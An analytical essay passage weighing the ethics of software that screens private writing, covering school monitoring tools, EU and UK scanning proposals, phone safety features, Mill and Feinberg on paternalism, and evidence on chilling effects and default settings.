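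Administrators also find some value in false alarms. A counsellor in Vancouver said such alarms let her meet pupils she might not have met otherwise. In Lawrence, officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school board member there defended it as a trade "for the greater good".

Monitoring can lead pupils to censor themselves or evade it. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. No district's figures would show the searches she avoided. A Vancouver counsellor who considered Gaggle good at catching self-harm said that pupils find ways around it once they know it is flagging them. If so, the software may gradually detect fewer of the pupils it is most supposed to help.

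### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Individual rescues show that monitoring can help, but they don't show whether it reduces suicides or attacks overall. A 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks, and Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing a measurable effect on suicide or violence.

The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of such screening on suicide rates is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, a preprint about software for detecting suicide risk. It compares 65 American counties that used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 others. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustments for population and region.

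The study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change in Beacon counties) − (change in other counties)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all the counties equally, such as a national rise in suicides, but not other things that changed only in the Beacon counties. For example, a district that buys this software may hire counsellors or train teachers at the same time, and the result would include their effects as well as Beacon's.

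The size of the result is also hard to explain by the software alone. The study measures suicides in whole counties, where some young people may attend schools without Beacon or have left school. Suppose Beacon covers a share s of a county's young people and the rest have the same suicide rate as in other counties. The fall among those it covers would then have to be:

26.4% / s

If Beacon covered half of these young people, their suicide rate would have to fall by about 53%. If it covered a quarter, the rate would have to fall by 106%, which is impossible. The software could explain the whole difference only if it reached a large share of young people and was extraordinarily effective. The preprint notes that causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian (2025) presents the analysis as its own and uses it to invite schools to request a demonstration.

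The Neosho district averaged two pupil suicides a year before it adopted Beacon, and had none in the four years before The Pitch's report. At the earlier rate, the probability of four years without a suicide would be about 0.03%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But districts tend to look for help after unusually bad years, which are often followed by better ones anyway. Clements had also spent years building a community-wide mental health task force, and she does not give the software all the credit.

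A fairer test would introduce monitoring in randomly chosen schools first and compare them with schools still waiting for it. Both groups should have the same number of counsellors, since a RAND researcher told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't prevent suicides if there are too few counsellors to respond. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor, so a second test could compare the software with hiring one.

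### Families who cannot opt out

Mill's principle would not forbid adults to protect pupils from themselves, because pupils are children. Parents would normally decide for them, but schools often don't give parents a choice. In Lawrence, a father who tried to opt his son out waited more than two weeks to be told he couldn't. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025) reports the pupils' allegation that the district had earlier said it would allow opt-outs on request.

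Neosho put consent to monitoring into the form that parents sign to get a school laptop. A parent who needs the laptop can't refuse the monitoring, so the signature isn't the free and specific agreement that valid consent requires. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey, 42% of parents said they would like to opt their child out of AI used for pupil safety. Many others wouldn't, and a district could respect both groups by asking about monitoring separately. It would then have to accept that some pupils at risk would go unmonitored.

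Nine current and former pupils in Lawrence sued their district in August 2025, arguing that it was searching everyone's writing without suspecting anyone. The district then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing it, and argued that many of the claims should fail because it no longer used Gaggle. A federal judge later rejected that argument and let the free speech and unreasonable search claims continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of pupils who had graduated because the district no longer monitors them.

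The pupils had also asked for documents about the switch, and the district kept them waiting for months. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the judge ordered the district to hand the documents over and pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. A jury trial is due in January 2027.

Families can also get screening stopped by persuading the people in charge. Durham's school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing about the outed pupil and about another pupil whose teacher had promised confidentiality without knowing that the school was testing the software.

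### Child safety features on phones

Phone makers have mostly chosen a narrower design for children. Apple's Communication Safety checks photos and videos for nudity on the child's own device, blurs what it finds and offers the child ways to get help. Google Messages has a similar check for nude images. Neither feature checks the text of a message, so neither would be triggered if Maria's teenage daughter typed an insult or wrote about hurting herself.

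Apple planned to notify parents if a child under 13 chose to view or send a nude image. Critics warned that this could expose gay and transgender children to hostile parents, and Apple dropped the notification before it released the feature in 2021. The released version warns the child, offers help, and lets the child choose whether to message an adult, so the child controls who finds out.

Parents who want to know what their children write can use other products, such as Bark, which scans text and can send alerts. A school district in New Franklin, Missouri, uses a free version that alerts only the school. Its technology director told The Pitch that she was unsure about paying for a version that also alerts parents, because "sometimes parents are the biggest part of the issue". A child who writes about violence at home would be in more danger if the alert went to the person responsible.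 Unlike a counsellor, who can read the message and then choose whom to call, software that reports automatically must have its recipient set in advance.

### Scanning for child abuse material in the EU and the UK

Governments have proposed a different use of scanning, in which the sender is the suspect. The best-known example is the EU's draft regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal would have covered encrypted messages. In November 2025, the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025).

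*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (anoni.net community, 2026) explains that by 1 December 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content altogether. Until 3 April 2028, a temporary regulation lets companies scan unencrypted messages if they choose. The permanent rules are still in dispute, and the next round of negotiations is due on 8 December.

Whether the rules will cover text depends largely on whether they include grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending abuse. The community's fuller Chinese edition, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable from November and reports that at least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval.

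Grooming is much harder to detect than a known image. Software can detect a known image by comparing the image's fingerprint with a list, much as Apple's keyboard compares phrases with a list. To detect grooming, it has to interpret a conversation, and it runs into the same problems as a toxicity classifier. Because grooming is rare, most alarms could be false, and each false alarm might lead to an innocent person being accused of a very serious crime.

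Calling this scanning "voluntary" is misleading, because the company chooses it and the users whose messages are scanned have not meaningfully agreed to it. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the dispute as one between voluntary scanning of all users and compulsory scanning of suspects. Compulsory scanning is harder on companies but would affect far fewer people, and someone outside the company would have to give a reason for each search.

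Supporters argue that the present rules leave abuse undetected. According to the cable, a Spanish delegate said that organisations in Spain had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok, and the Commission believed that legal uncertainty kept some companies from searching throughout the EU. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. That is a good argument for searching for known images on unencrypted services, but not for using software that interprets private conversations.

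Security researchers object most strongly to client-side scanning, which now seems to be outside the EU's plans. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), leading cryptographers and security researchers concluded that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Whoever controls the list of forbidden content can add to it, and phone owners can't check what it contains. The scanner also gives attackers a new target, and determined criminals can avoid it by using other software.

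In an open letter, nearly 600 security and privacy scientists also urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, as Breyer (2026) reported on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Breyer is a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the regulation.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require services to use approved technology to find child abuse content, including in private messages. This power is not limited to images. While the bill was going through Parliament, ministers said Ofcom would not use it on encrypted messages until that was technically feasible. In December 2025, the government added the goal of making it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images on their devices. This would rely on blocking images, so it is closer to Apple's feature than to Gaggle.

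### Which purposes people accept

Public support for scanning depends heavily on its purpose. In *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning* (2023), Geierhaas and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Germans about five purposes, from finding child abuse material to catching people who evade tax. Most accepted client-side scanning for child abuse and terrorism, but support was much lower for less serious offences. Only 20% of supporters said they were not worried about misuse.

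Those worries are reasonable, because an update could make the same scanner search for any of these things. A person who accepts scanning for child abuse images cannot limit the scanner to that use. The survey also doesn't support reporting rudeness or arguments like Maria's, which are further from terrorism than tax evasion is.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites studies in which most parents, teachers and school administrators support monitoring to find pupils who may harm themselves or others, while pupils' own attitudes are mixed. The software mostly checks the drafts of pupils rather than of the adults who approve. Even a large majority cannot consent for someone who objects, although its support can give a legislature or a school board a reason to act to protect other people.

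### Filtering on North Korean phones

In 2025, the BBC reported on a phone smuggled out of North Korea that rewrites its user's words for the state. If someone types "oppa", a word for an older brother that South Korean women also use for a boyfriend, the phone changes it to "comrade" and warns that the word is only for siblings. It changes "South Korea" to "puppet state". Every five minutes it takes a screenshot and stores it in a folder that the user can't open but the authorities apparently can.

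The phone's technology is ordinary, since autocorrect also replaces words and Gaggle also works from screenshots. Like the pupils in Lawrence, the phone's owner cannot turn the checks off. But the pupils could find out which company was reading their work, write about it in their school newspaper and take the district to court. Parents in Durham could persuade an elected board to cancel the contract. North Koreans have no independent courts or newspapers, and no legal phone without the state's controls.

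The purposes also differ. A school that reads a pupil's diary for signs of suicide risk may be intrusive and mistaken, but it is trying to keep the pupil alive. The North Korean phone is designed to enforce loyalty to the government and keep out South Korean culture. Changing the word when a woman calls her boyfriend "oppa" protects nobody, because she is harming neither herself nor anyone else.

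## Weighing the writer's autonomy against preventing harm

The North Korean phone is easy to condemn because it prevents no harm. A keyboard that catches threats or scams may prevent some, so judging it means weighing that benefit against the writer's loss of autonomy.

### The case for stepping in

Threats and abuse harm other people. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime happens. Software that stops a threat before it is sent intervenes at that stage, so the target is never frightened and nobody has to suspend or prosecute the sender.

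Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) counts anger, deception, impulse, exhaustion and severe time pressure among the things that make a choice less voluntary. Several of these may affect someone typing angrily late at night. When only the person himself was at risk, Mill usually allowed others to do no more than warn him, but he made an exception for anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

A warning also takes little time to dismiss. If Maria needs three seconds for each of the 445 notices in the earlier example, she loses about 22 minutes a year, or about a minute and a half for each of the 14 messages she changed. Many people would accept that to avoid insulting a relative.

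Mill thought the law could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains. That reasoning suits a scam warning better than a tone warning, since Maria already knows that "bastard" is rude.

Cass Sunstein, who developed libertarian paternalism with Thaler, argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015) that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, because people always choose in some setting that influences them. He adds that concern for people's welfare or autonomy often requires nudges. *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025) repeats his argument that such influence is inevitable.

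The argument that designers can't avoid choosing works well for predictive text, because a keyboard with room for three suggestions must leave out almost every word. But designers can avoid a tone check by not building one. Leaving it out has consequences too, but that doesn't justify adding it. Sunstein also accepts objections to nudges with illicit ends, and to well-meant manipulation, especially if people haven't consented. He thinks a convincing objection is less likely when a legitimate nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny, which Apple's phrase list is not.

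### The case for leaving drafts alone

Mill's list of liberties begins with "the inward domain of consciousness", and a draft is closer to that domain than a published opinion. Someone may type an accusation to find out whether she believes it. If the AI shows her a notice halfway through, she has to consider how the accusation looks before she has decided whether it is true.

Screening might also cause writers to lose skills. Mill compared judgement to a muscle that grows only with use, and Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, warned that adults treated as children will come to be like children. *Reactive Writers* cites research in which people who wrote with a language model showed weaker neural connectivity and less mental engagement than people who wrote alone. But that research concerns assistants that help compose the text. A warning leaves the rewording to the writer and might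 even exercise her judgement, so the worry applies more to automatic rewrites than to warnings.

Unrequested help can also make writers feel managed, according to *Who Owns the Text* (2026), which recommends making suggestions only when the writer asks. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) reports that people who engaged more with AI suggestions while writing about gratitude felt less in control of their writing. This is only an association, and people who already felt unsure may have relied on the suggestions more.

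For the purposes of the harm principle, Feinberg counts something as harm only if it both sets back a person's interests and wrongs them, and nobody is wronged by what they freely accept. Friends who greet each other with obscenities in private therefore do no harm. He even thought it would be a pity if "dirty words" disappeared, because people use them to express deep feeling, bear pain, banter and insult with emphasis, uses that a toxicity score does not take into account.

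Mill's best-known practical argument is that the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders must rely on "general presumptions" that may be wrong or may not fit the case. A toxicity classifier applies such a presumption, since it predicts how people would react to Maria's words without any information about her or her brother. But Mill thought the majority was more often right about duties to others than about how someone should run her own life. And in a scam, a company may know more than the user, for example that the same number has contacted thousands of people that day. Mill's argument from knowledge is therefore a strong reason not to judge Maria's tone, but only a weak reason not to warn her about fraud.

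A writer can't leave system-wide screening as easily as she could leave a forum, because it covers everything she writes, including her diary and her messages to her doctor. She can replace a keyboard that screens her writing, but an assistant built into the operating system may be harder to avoid. Mill complained that public opinion made people in his day live "under the eye of a hostile and dreaded censorship", and that they had begun to want only what was customary. Applying one company's idea of acceptable language in every app could have a similar effect, even if no one were punished.

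### Evidence on self-censorship

Germany's Constitutional Court has reasoned that people who are unsure whether anyone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention with it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the passage in a discussion of advertising that tracks people online. Researchers have tested the idea by studying events that suddenly made people feel watched.

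Penney's *Chilling Effects* examined Wikipedia traffic after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the US government's PRISM surveillance programme. The study covered 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic immediately fell by nearly 30%, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and it fell further for subjects that survey respondents considered especially private.

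That last result makes fear of surveillance a more likely explanation than a general loss of interest. But Penney could not randomly assign who heard about the leaks, and other things were changing at the time. For example, interest in terrorism may have been fading after the Boston Marathon bombing that April. The study also measured reading rather than writing, and it concerned government surveillance.

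A more recent study, *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), examined how economists' writing changed after a list of terms flagged by the US government became public in early 2025. It compared economists at universities that rely heavily on federal funding with other economists in the US and the UK. Those at the more dependent universities cut back on content about gender, race and the environment that used the flagged terms.

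The result was similar when the researchers left out papers that acknowledged federal funding, so they suggest that self-censorship may explain it better than cancelled grants. The comparison with less dependent universities helps to rule out a field-wide change in fashion, although the more dependent ones may have differed in other ways. Some authors may also have changed their vocabulary but kept their subject. The economists had reason to fear for their universities' money, while a keyboard notice doesn't put anyone's income at risk.

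How much people censor themselves seems to depend heavily on the likely consequences of what they write. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) mathematically models how people weigh their wish to dissent against surveillance, the authority's tolerance and the severity of punishment. It cites evidence that personal legal threats and some government surveillance silenced people more than statutes did. A keyboard that reports its user should therefore cause more self-censorship than one that shows her a private notice.

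None of these studies tested a keyboard that only warns. The man who toned down his messages to avoid Warner and colleagues' notice shows that such a keyboard can lead people to censor themselves, but not how often this happens. Researchers could measure it by giving volunteers the same keyboard, telling a random half that it checks drafts, and comparing what the two groups write about sensitive subjects.

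### Spellcheck, missing suggestions and small pressures

Defenders of screening can rightly point out that spellcheck also processes every word and changes some of them, yet hardly anyone calls it oppressive, so processing a draft cannot be the whole objection. A tone check differs from spellcheck because it may work against what the writer wants. Mill justified holding back the man at the damaged bridge on the grounds that liberty "consists in doing what one desires", and the man does not desire to fall into the river. Similarly, Maria does not want to misspell "receive", so spellcheck helps her do what she set out to do. But she may well want to call her brother a bastard, and a tone check prompts her to reconsider whether she should.

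Declining to suggest a phrase is much milder than forbidding it. Critics reply that being free to refuse a suggestion is not enough. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use AI-generated text does not by itself give a person control over what it does.

Mill thought a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differed from a ban only in degree, because "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who can't afford it. Similarly, a missing word suggestion barely slows most people, but it may be a prohibition for someone who types by moving her eyes. Yet Mill accepted that a state which has to tax something may choose alcohol. By the same reasoning, designers who have to leave most words out of a keyboard's suggestions may start with slurs. They could not use this argument to defend a 30-second delay, because no keyboard needs one.

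*Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that Feinberg rejected hard paternalism no matter how small the coercion or how large the harm, so he would not accept that a delay is justified just because it is short. He was writing about the state, and a phone company cannot fine or imprison anyone. But a company that locks the keyboard of someone who has made up her mind still needs a better reason than that the delay is short.

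If one in 26 of Maria's 363 false alarms a year leads her to drop or weaken a harmless message, the warnings spoil as many messages as they improve. Nobody has measured that rate for a keyboard. The warnings also push millions of people who use the same keyboard in the same direction, whereas friends who advise one another disagree, so their influence partly cancels out.

Secrecy makes this harder to correct, but publishing the rules is also risky. The economists could avoid the flagged words only because they knew about the list, and keyboard users might likewise start avoiding phrases they learn are unwelcome. The risk should be small if using the phrases has no consequences, so it is a better argument against attaching penalties to a list than against publishing it.

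Mill warned that governments can abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because almost any legitimate freedom can be described as making some offence easier. This is a weakness in the argument that prevention spares everyone a punishment. Unlike a court, which has to identify what a person did, a filter acts on what she might do. If it stops the message, there may be no case for anyone to examine.

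### A scam victim about to send bank details

A stranger posing as Maria's bank asks for her password, and she types it. In this case, the screening protects Maria herself. Feinberg thinks that when people rarely do something knowingly but often do it by mistake, there is reason to check before letting them go ahead. His reasoning applies to Maria because hardly anyone knowingly gives a banking password to an impostor.

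How far an onlooker may go depends on the stakes, as two of Feinberg's examples show. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast because he thinks it is strawberry, a friendly word is enough. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, an onlooker must step in to find out whether he knows what he is doing. Maria's case is closer to the arsenic, because stolen money can be hard to recover. A proportionate response would be to notify her that the number is not her bank's, give her the real one, and impose a short hold.

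Soft paternalism justifies holding Maria's message only until she understands the danger, and it can be hard to tell when she does. Suppose the scammer has told her that the bank is using a new number and that she should ignore any warning. If she reads the notice and disbelieves it, she is still acting on a mistake, and one more check would be justified. But if the designers treat every refusal as proof that she has not understood, she can never send the message, and the soft paternalism has become hard. They could instead show one notice, ask for one confirmation, and then send the message. This would fail to protect some victims, but it would also let a man send his card details to his mother.

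### An insult to a friend

Maria's oldest friend is late for dinner, and Maria types, "Where are you, you useless idiot?" If the aim of screening this message is to protect the friend, soft paternalism is irrelevant, and the harm principle gives little support for screening. The friend may enjoy this kind of abuse, and if she doesn't, she can say so or mute Maria. She could also have her own phone filter incoming messages, which would protect her without anyone checking Maria's drafts.

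The aim might instead be to stop Maria from damaging a friendship while she is angry. But Feinberg doubts that anger always makes a choice less voluntary. He asks whether a decision to stop doing favours for someone who has wronged us must be involuntary just because we make it in anger. A quick-tempered person may also be acting in character. Since an apology can usually repair the damage, this case is closer to the jam example. It supports at most a notice that Maria can dismiss, preferably one she has asked for, and not a delay or a block.

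A long campaign of abuse against a former partner can do serious harm, and the victim has not consented to it. But the victim already has the messages and can show them to the platform or the police, so stopping the abuse doesn't require checking everyone's drafts.

### A threat to a stranger

After an argument online, a man types to a stranger, "I know where you live. I'll be there tonight." Interfering with this message is meant to protect the stranger, so the justification is the harm principle. Soft paternalism adds nothing, because it makes no difference to the stranger whether the man is calm or furious. If he has thought the threat over carefully, the case for interfering is at least as strong.

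A warning that the message may be a crime is easy to justify, and so is a short delay. A block is also easy to justify in principle, because receiving the threat would itself be harmful. But Mill's would-be criminal was "evidently" preparing a crime, and software rarely has evidence that clear. Mill also wrote that the press should be free to say corn-dealers starve the poor, but that someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment. Likewise, the man's words could be a song lyric, or a victim could be copying a threat she received into a message to the police, and a block would stop her from reporting it.

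Blocking a man's threat to go to a stranger's house spares the stranger the fear, but it also removes the warning and does not stop the man from going. Once the message is blocked, only an automatic report to the police could bring help, and most such reports would be mistaken. Suppose one message in a million is a serious threat, and the software detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would produce about 1,100 false reports for every correct one. Automatic reporting would therefore be disproportionate. If the message is delivered, the stranger can report it with a much better idea of what it means.

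### A diary entry about suicide

A woman writes in her phone's notes app that she doesn't want to be alive any more. The purpose of screening her note is to protect her, and the possible harm is as serious and irreversible as any. Feinberg's standards for a voluntary choice are strictest for harms like this. He would let others restrain a man who tries to kill himself in a sudden drug-induced frenzy, because that isn't the man's real choice.

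A diary entry about suicide is not an attempt, and it may not express a decision. The writer may be describing a bad night or remembering one from years ago, or writing may be how she gets through it. Soft paternalism could justify interfering with a dangerous choice, but writing the entry is not one. Blocking it would take away an outlet without making her safer.

The proportionate response is to quietly offer the writer help, such as a crisis line number and an easy way to message someone she trusts. She should be able to dismiss the offer, and the check should run on the phone and keep no record. *Supporting Without Taking Over* likewise asks designers to collect as little emotionally sensitive writing as possible, and rejects using its findings to infer people's mental health for consequential decisions.

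Reporting her is much harder to justify. If a friend read that she had a plan for tonight, soft paternalism would support calling for help, even against her wishes, because she might not be making a voluntary choice. The same reasoning would justify a report from software that could reliably identify such an emergency. It does not justify a report based on sad words alone, which could teach her to stop writing them. Soft paternalism also would not support intervening if an adult with a painful terminal illness had thought calmly about ending her life. Feinberg would accept a lower standard of voluntariness from her than from a depressed young person, and once her choice met it, only a hard paternalist would override it.

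## Defaults and consent

If Maria had asked her phone to offer help on bad nights, or to hold her messages while she is angry, the objections to either would be much weaker. A company may therefore defend its screening by saying that users agreed to it, or at least never turned it off, but many of them may just have kept the default setting.

### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three reasons why people stay with an option that someone else selected for them. They may take it as advice, see it as something they already have, or find it easier to do nothing. If Maria's new phone came with a tone check switched on, she might assume the maker recommends it, feel that turning it off means giving up a protection, and not bother to look for the switch.

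*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people judge gains and losses relative to the default. If a service tracks them from the start, they see privacy as an extra, and few will pay for it. If it doesn't, they see tracking as a loss, and few will accept it for a small reward. So Maria might keep a tone check that came switched on, but decline a prompt to turn on the same check.

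To measure the effect, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons, with 73,675 participants, between an option that people had to choose and the same option selected in advance. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average with the option preselected − average without) / standard deviation

Across 58 comparisons, the average effect size of defaults was 0.68. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

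Time pressure may explain some of this variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports experiments in which defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or none when they took longer. People setting up a new phone usually want to start using it soon, so defaults are likely to have a large effect there.

### The dispute over publication bias

Published averages can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. This publication bias is central to a dispute about nudges, which include defaults. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results for many sorts of nudge and reported an average effect size of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in a reply, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*,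 as did Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Later summaries were broader. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, describes one that combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) covered nudges and other methods, such as financial incentives.

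| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Average d before correction | Average d after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | Nudges that change how a choice is structured, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08, depending on the method |
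| Summary in *Emotion Beyond Bias* | All nudges | 0.27 | 0.004 or 0.29, depending on the method |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Many ways of changing behaviour | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The evidence for defaults has held up better in the dispute than the evidence for other nudges, but it is still uncertain. Jachimowicz and colleagues' correction raised their estimate because it suggested that studies with large effects were missing, though they advise caution because the studies differed so much. For the wider group that includes defaults, Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.43, and they call the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support.

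The research blog Data Colada also argues that averaging the results of unlike nudge studies produces a meaningless number. Replication Index adds that the corrected averages near zero depend on assuming that the true effects are spread symmetrically. Some nudges could still work well while most do almost nothing. But published results are a poor guide to what an ordinary nudge will do. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that trials by two government nudge units found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals.

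For a phone setting, evidence from real settings is more useful than these averages. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals telling AI companies not to train on their content. When a web platform or hosting company added the signal by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had it, but when owners had to switch it on, at most 2.1% did.

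The owners chose their platforms, and nobody assigned the settings at random, so the default may not explain the whole gap. But owners' wishes are unlikely to differ that much between platforms. Lawenda calls such a signal "delegated consent", because the company sets it on behalf of its customers. A phone maker measures something similar if it turns on a tone check for everyone and counts the people who leave it on.

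### What the Nextdoor trials found

The two Nextdoor trials show that people may seldom use a switch even when it is in front of them. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros report on 100,000 users in each trial, half with a filter and half without. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, but the researchers controlled the analysis.

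In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment if a member had reported it as hurtful and a model predicted that moderators would probably vote to remove it. Readers could bring the hidden comments back with a switch on each post, but they used it less than 1% of the times it appeared. The filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, probably because many people had read them before anyone reported them.

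The second trial began in November 2023 and used a much stronger filter. Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective almost as soon as people wrote them and hid those that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Yet people visited, read and wrote about as much as before, and they wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only other change was a slight drop in the average toxicity of the comments they read.

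Grüning and Katsaros think the filters failed to change behaviour because they were opaque, so people never learned that Nextdoor had hidden what they wrote. A simpler reason may also be that readers hardly noticed the missing posts, since only about one post view in 1,700 in the second trial's control group was of an offensive post. The trials measured only what people did on the network, so they may have missed good or bad effects on how people felt or what they thought of their neighbours.

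### What rare opting out means

The figure of under 1% does not prove that readers were content, though a company could present it that way. Many may have been, since few people go looking for insults, but some may not have noticed the switch and others may not have cared enough to tap it. The figure is also a share of instances rather than of people, so a rate of 1% could mean that one reader in a hundred always used the switch, or that every reader used it one time in a hundred.

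Nextdoor could have started a random half of the readers with the filter off to test whether people kept it on because they were content with it or only because it was the default. If readers preferred the filter, most of that half would have turned it on. If they were indifferent or unaware of it, few people in either half would have changed the setting.

Asking everyone to choose is another way to test whether silence reflects people's wishes. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. So in that experiment, silence was a good guide to people's wishes when donating was the default and a bad guide when it was not. Nobody could have known this without the group that had to choose.

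The Nextdoor filter is also a weak precedent for a keyboard because it acted on what people read, not what they wrote. A reader loses little by missing a neighbour's insult, but a writer has her own message at stake when her phone questions or delays it. On Twitter, people posted 69% of prompted tweets unchanged. This suggests that people resist more when software interferes with what they are trying to say, although dismissing one prompt is not the same as turning a feature off.

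### Four designs against the conditions of consent

The table applies the conditions of valid consent to designs that already exist or that a company could easily introduce.

| Design | Free | Informed | Specific | Easy to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An iPhone keyboard's request for Full Access | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly |
| A tone check that an update adds and turns on | No | Only if the phone announces it | No | Only if there is a clear switch |
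| A hidden list with no setting | No | No | No | No |
| A parent's choice for a child | For the parent | For the parent, and for the child if someone explains it | If the parent can choose each feature separately | For the parent |

For an adult, the keyboard's permission request comes closest to real consent, because she has to act before anything happens. But one permission covers every use the developer makes of her typing. If she grants it to get better grammar suggestions, the developer can also send her drafts to a server to check their tone. The request lists what the keyboard could do, so she doesn't learn which of those things it will do. She can turn the permission off later, but that doesn't bring back the text already sent. The developer could fix most of this by asking separately about tone checking and letting her refuse it while keeping the grammar suggestions.

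An update is more troublesome because it can change what an earlier agreement covers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) criticises the idea that people consent once and for all, since a company may later use their data in ways they could not have foreseen. It describes how users of X, formerly Twitter, found in 2024 that a box allowing the company to train its AI on their posts was already ticked. In Brazil, people had to go through eight steps to reach the form for keeping their posts out of Meta's AI training.

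An update could let Maria's assistant judge the tone of messages that she had allowed it only to search. The assistant would be using the same access for a new purpose, so her first agreement would not cover the tone check. The phone should leave the check off until it has asked her separately and she has agreed.

Apple's phrase list fails every test, since users cannot agree to a rule they have never heard of. But asking their permission every time the list blocks a suggestion would be absurd. The intervention is so mild that it would be enough for Apple to publish the list and add a switch to turn it off, although leaving the switch alone would not amount to consent.

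A parent's choice is different because the parent is deciding whether software checks someone else's writing. Knodel and colleagues note that one person cannot consent for another unless the law lets them act on that person's behalf, as parents usually can for young children. This authority covers the child's drafts but not her friends' messages. It should also shrink as she grows up. A parent might turn on scam warnings for a nine-year-old without discussion, but a fifteen-year-old should at least know what the software checks and who receives any alert, so that she doesn't confide in a friend without realizing that her father may read it.

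### What disclosure can achieve

In the experiments on biased writing assistants, warnings and disclaimers did not reduce the assistants' influence. For nudges in general, *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports similar evidence that telling people about a nudge does not change how susceptible they are to it. Their susceptibility depends more on whether they already wanted the option the nudge favours.

If disclosure leaves the effect unchanged, a company can't claim that it has to hide a helpful nudge to make it work. But a notice alone may also not protect people who keep writing with a biased assistant.

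Disclosure is most useful before the influence begins, because Maria can then decide whether to use the assistant at all. It also lets people outside the company check whether the rules fit the purpose. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of the designer's intent as one of the features that affect whether a default is legitimate. For screening, that would mean telling Maria whether a warning is meant to protect her or the person she is writing to. But a notice is of little use if it doesn't come with a way to turn the screening off and her only alternative is to buy another phone.

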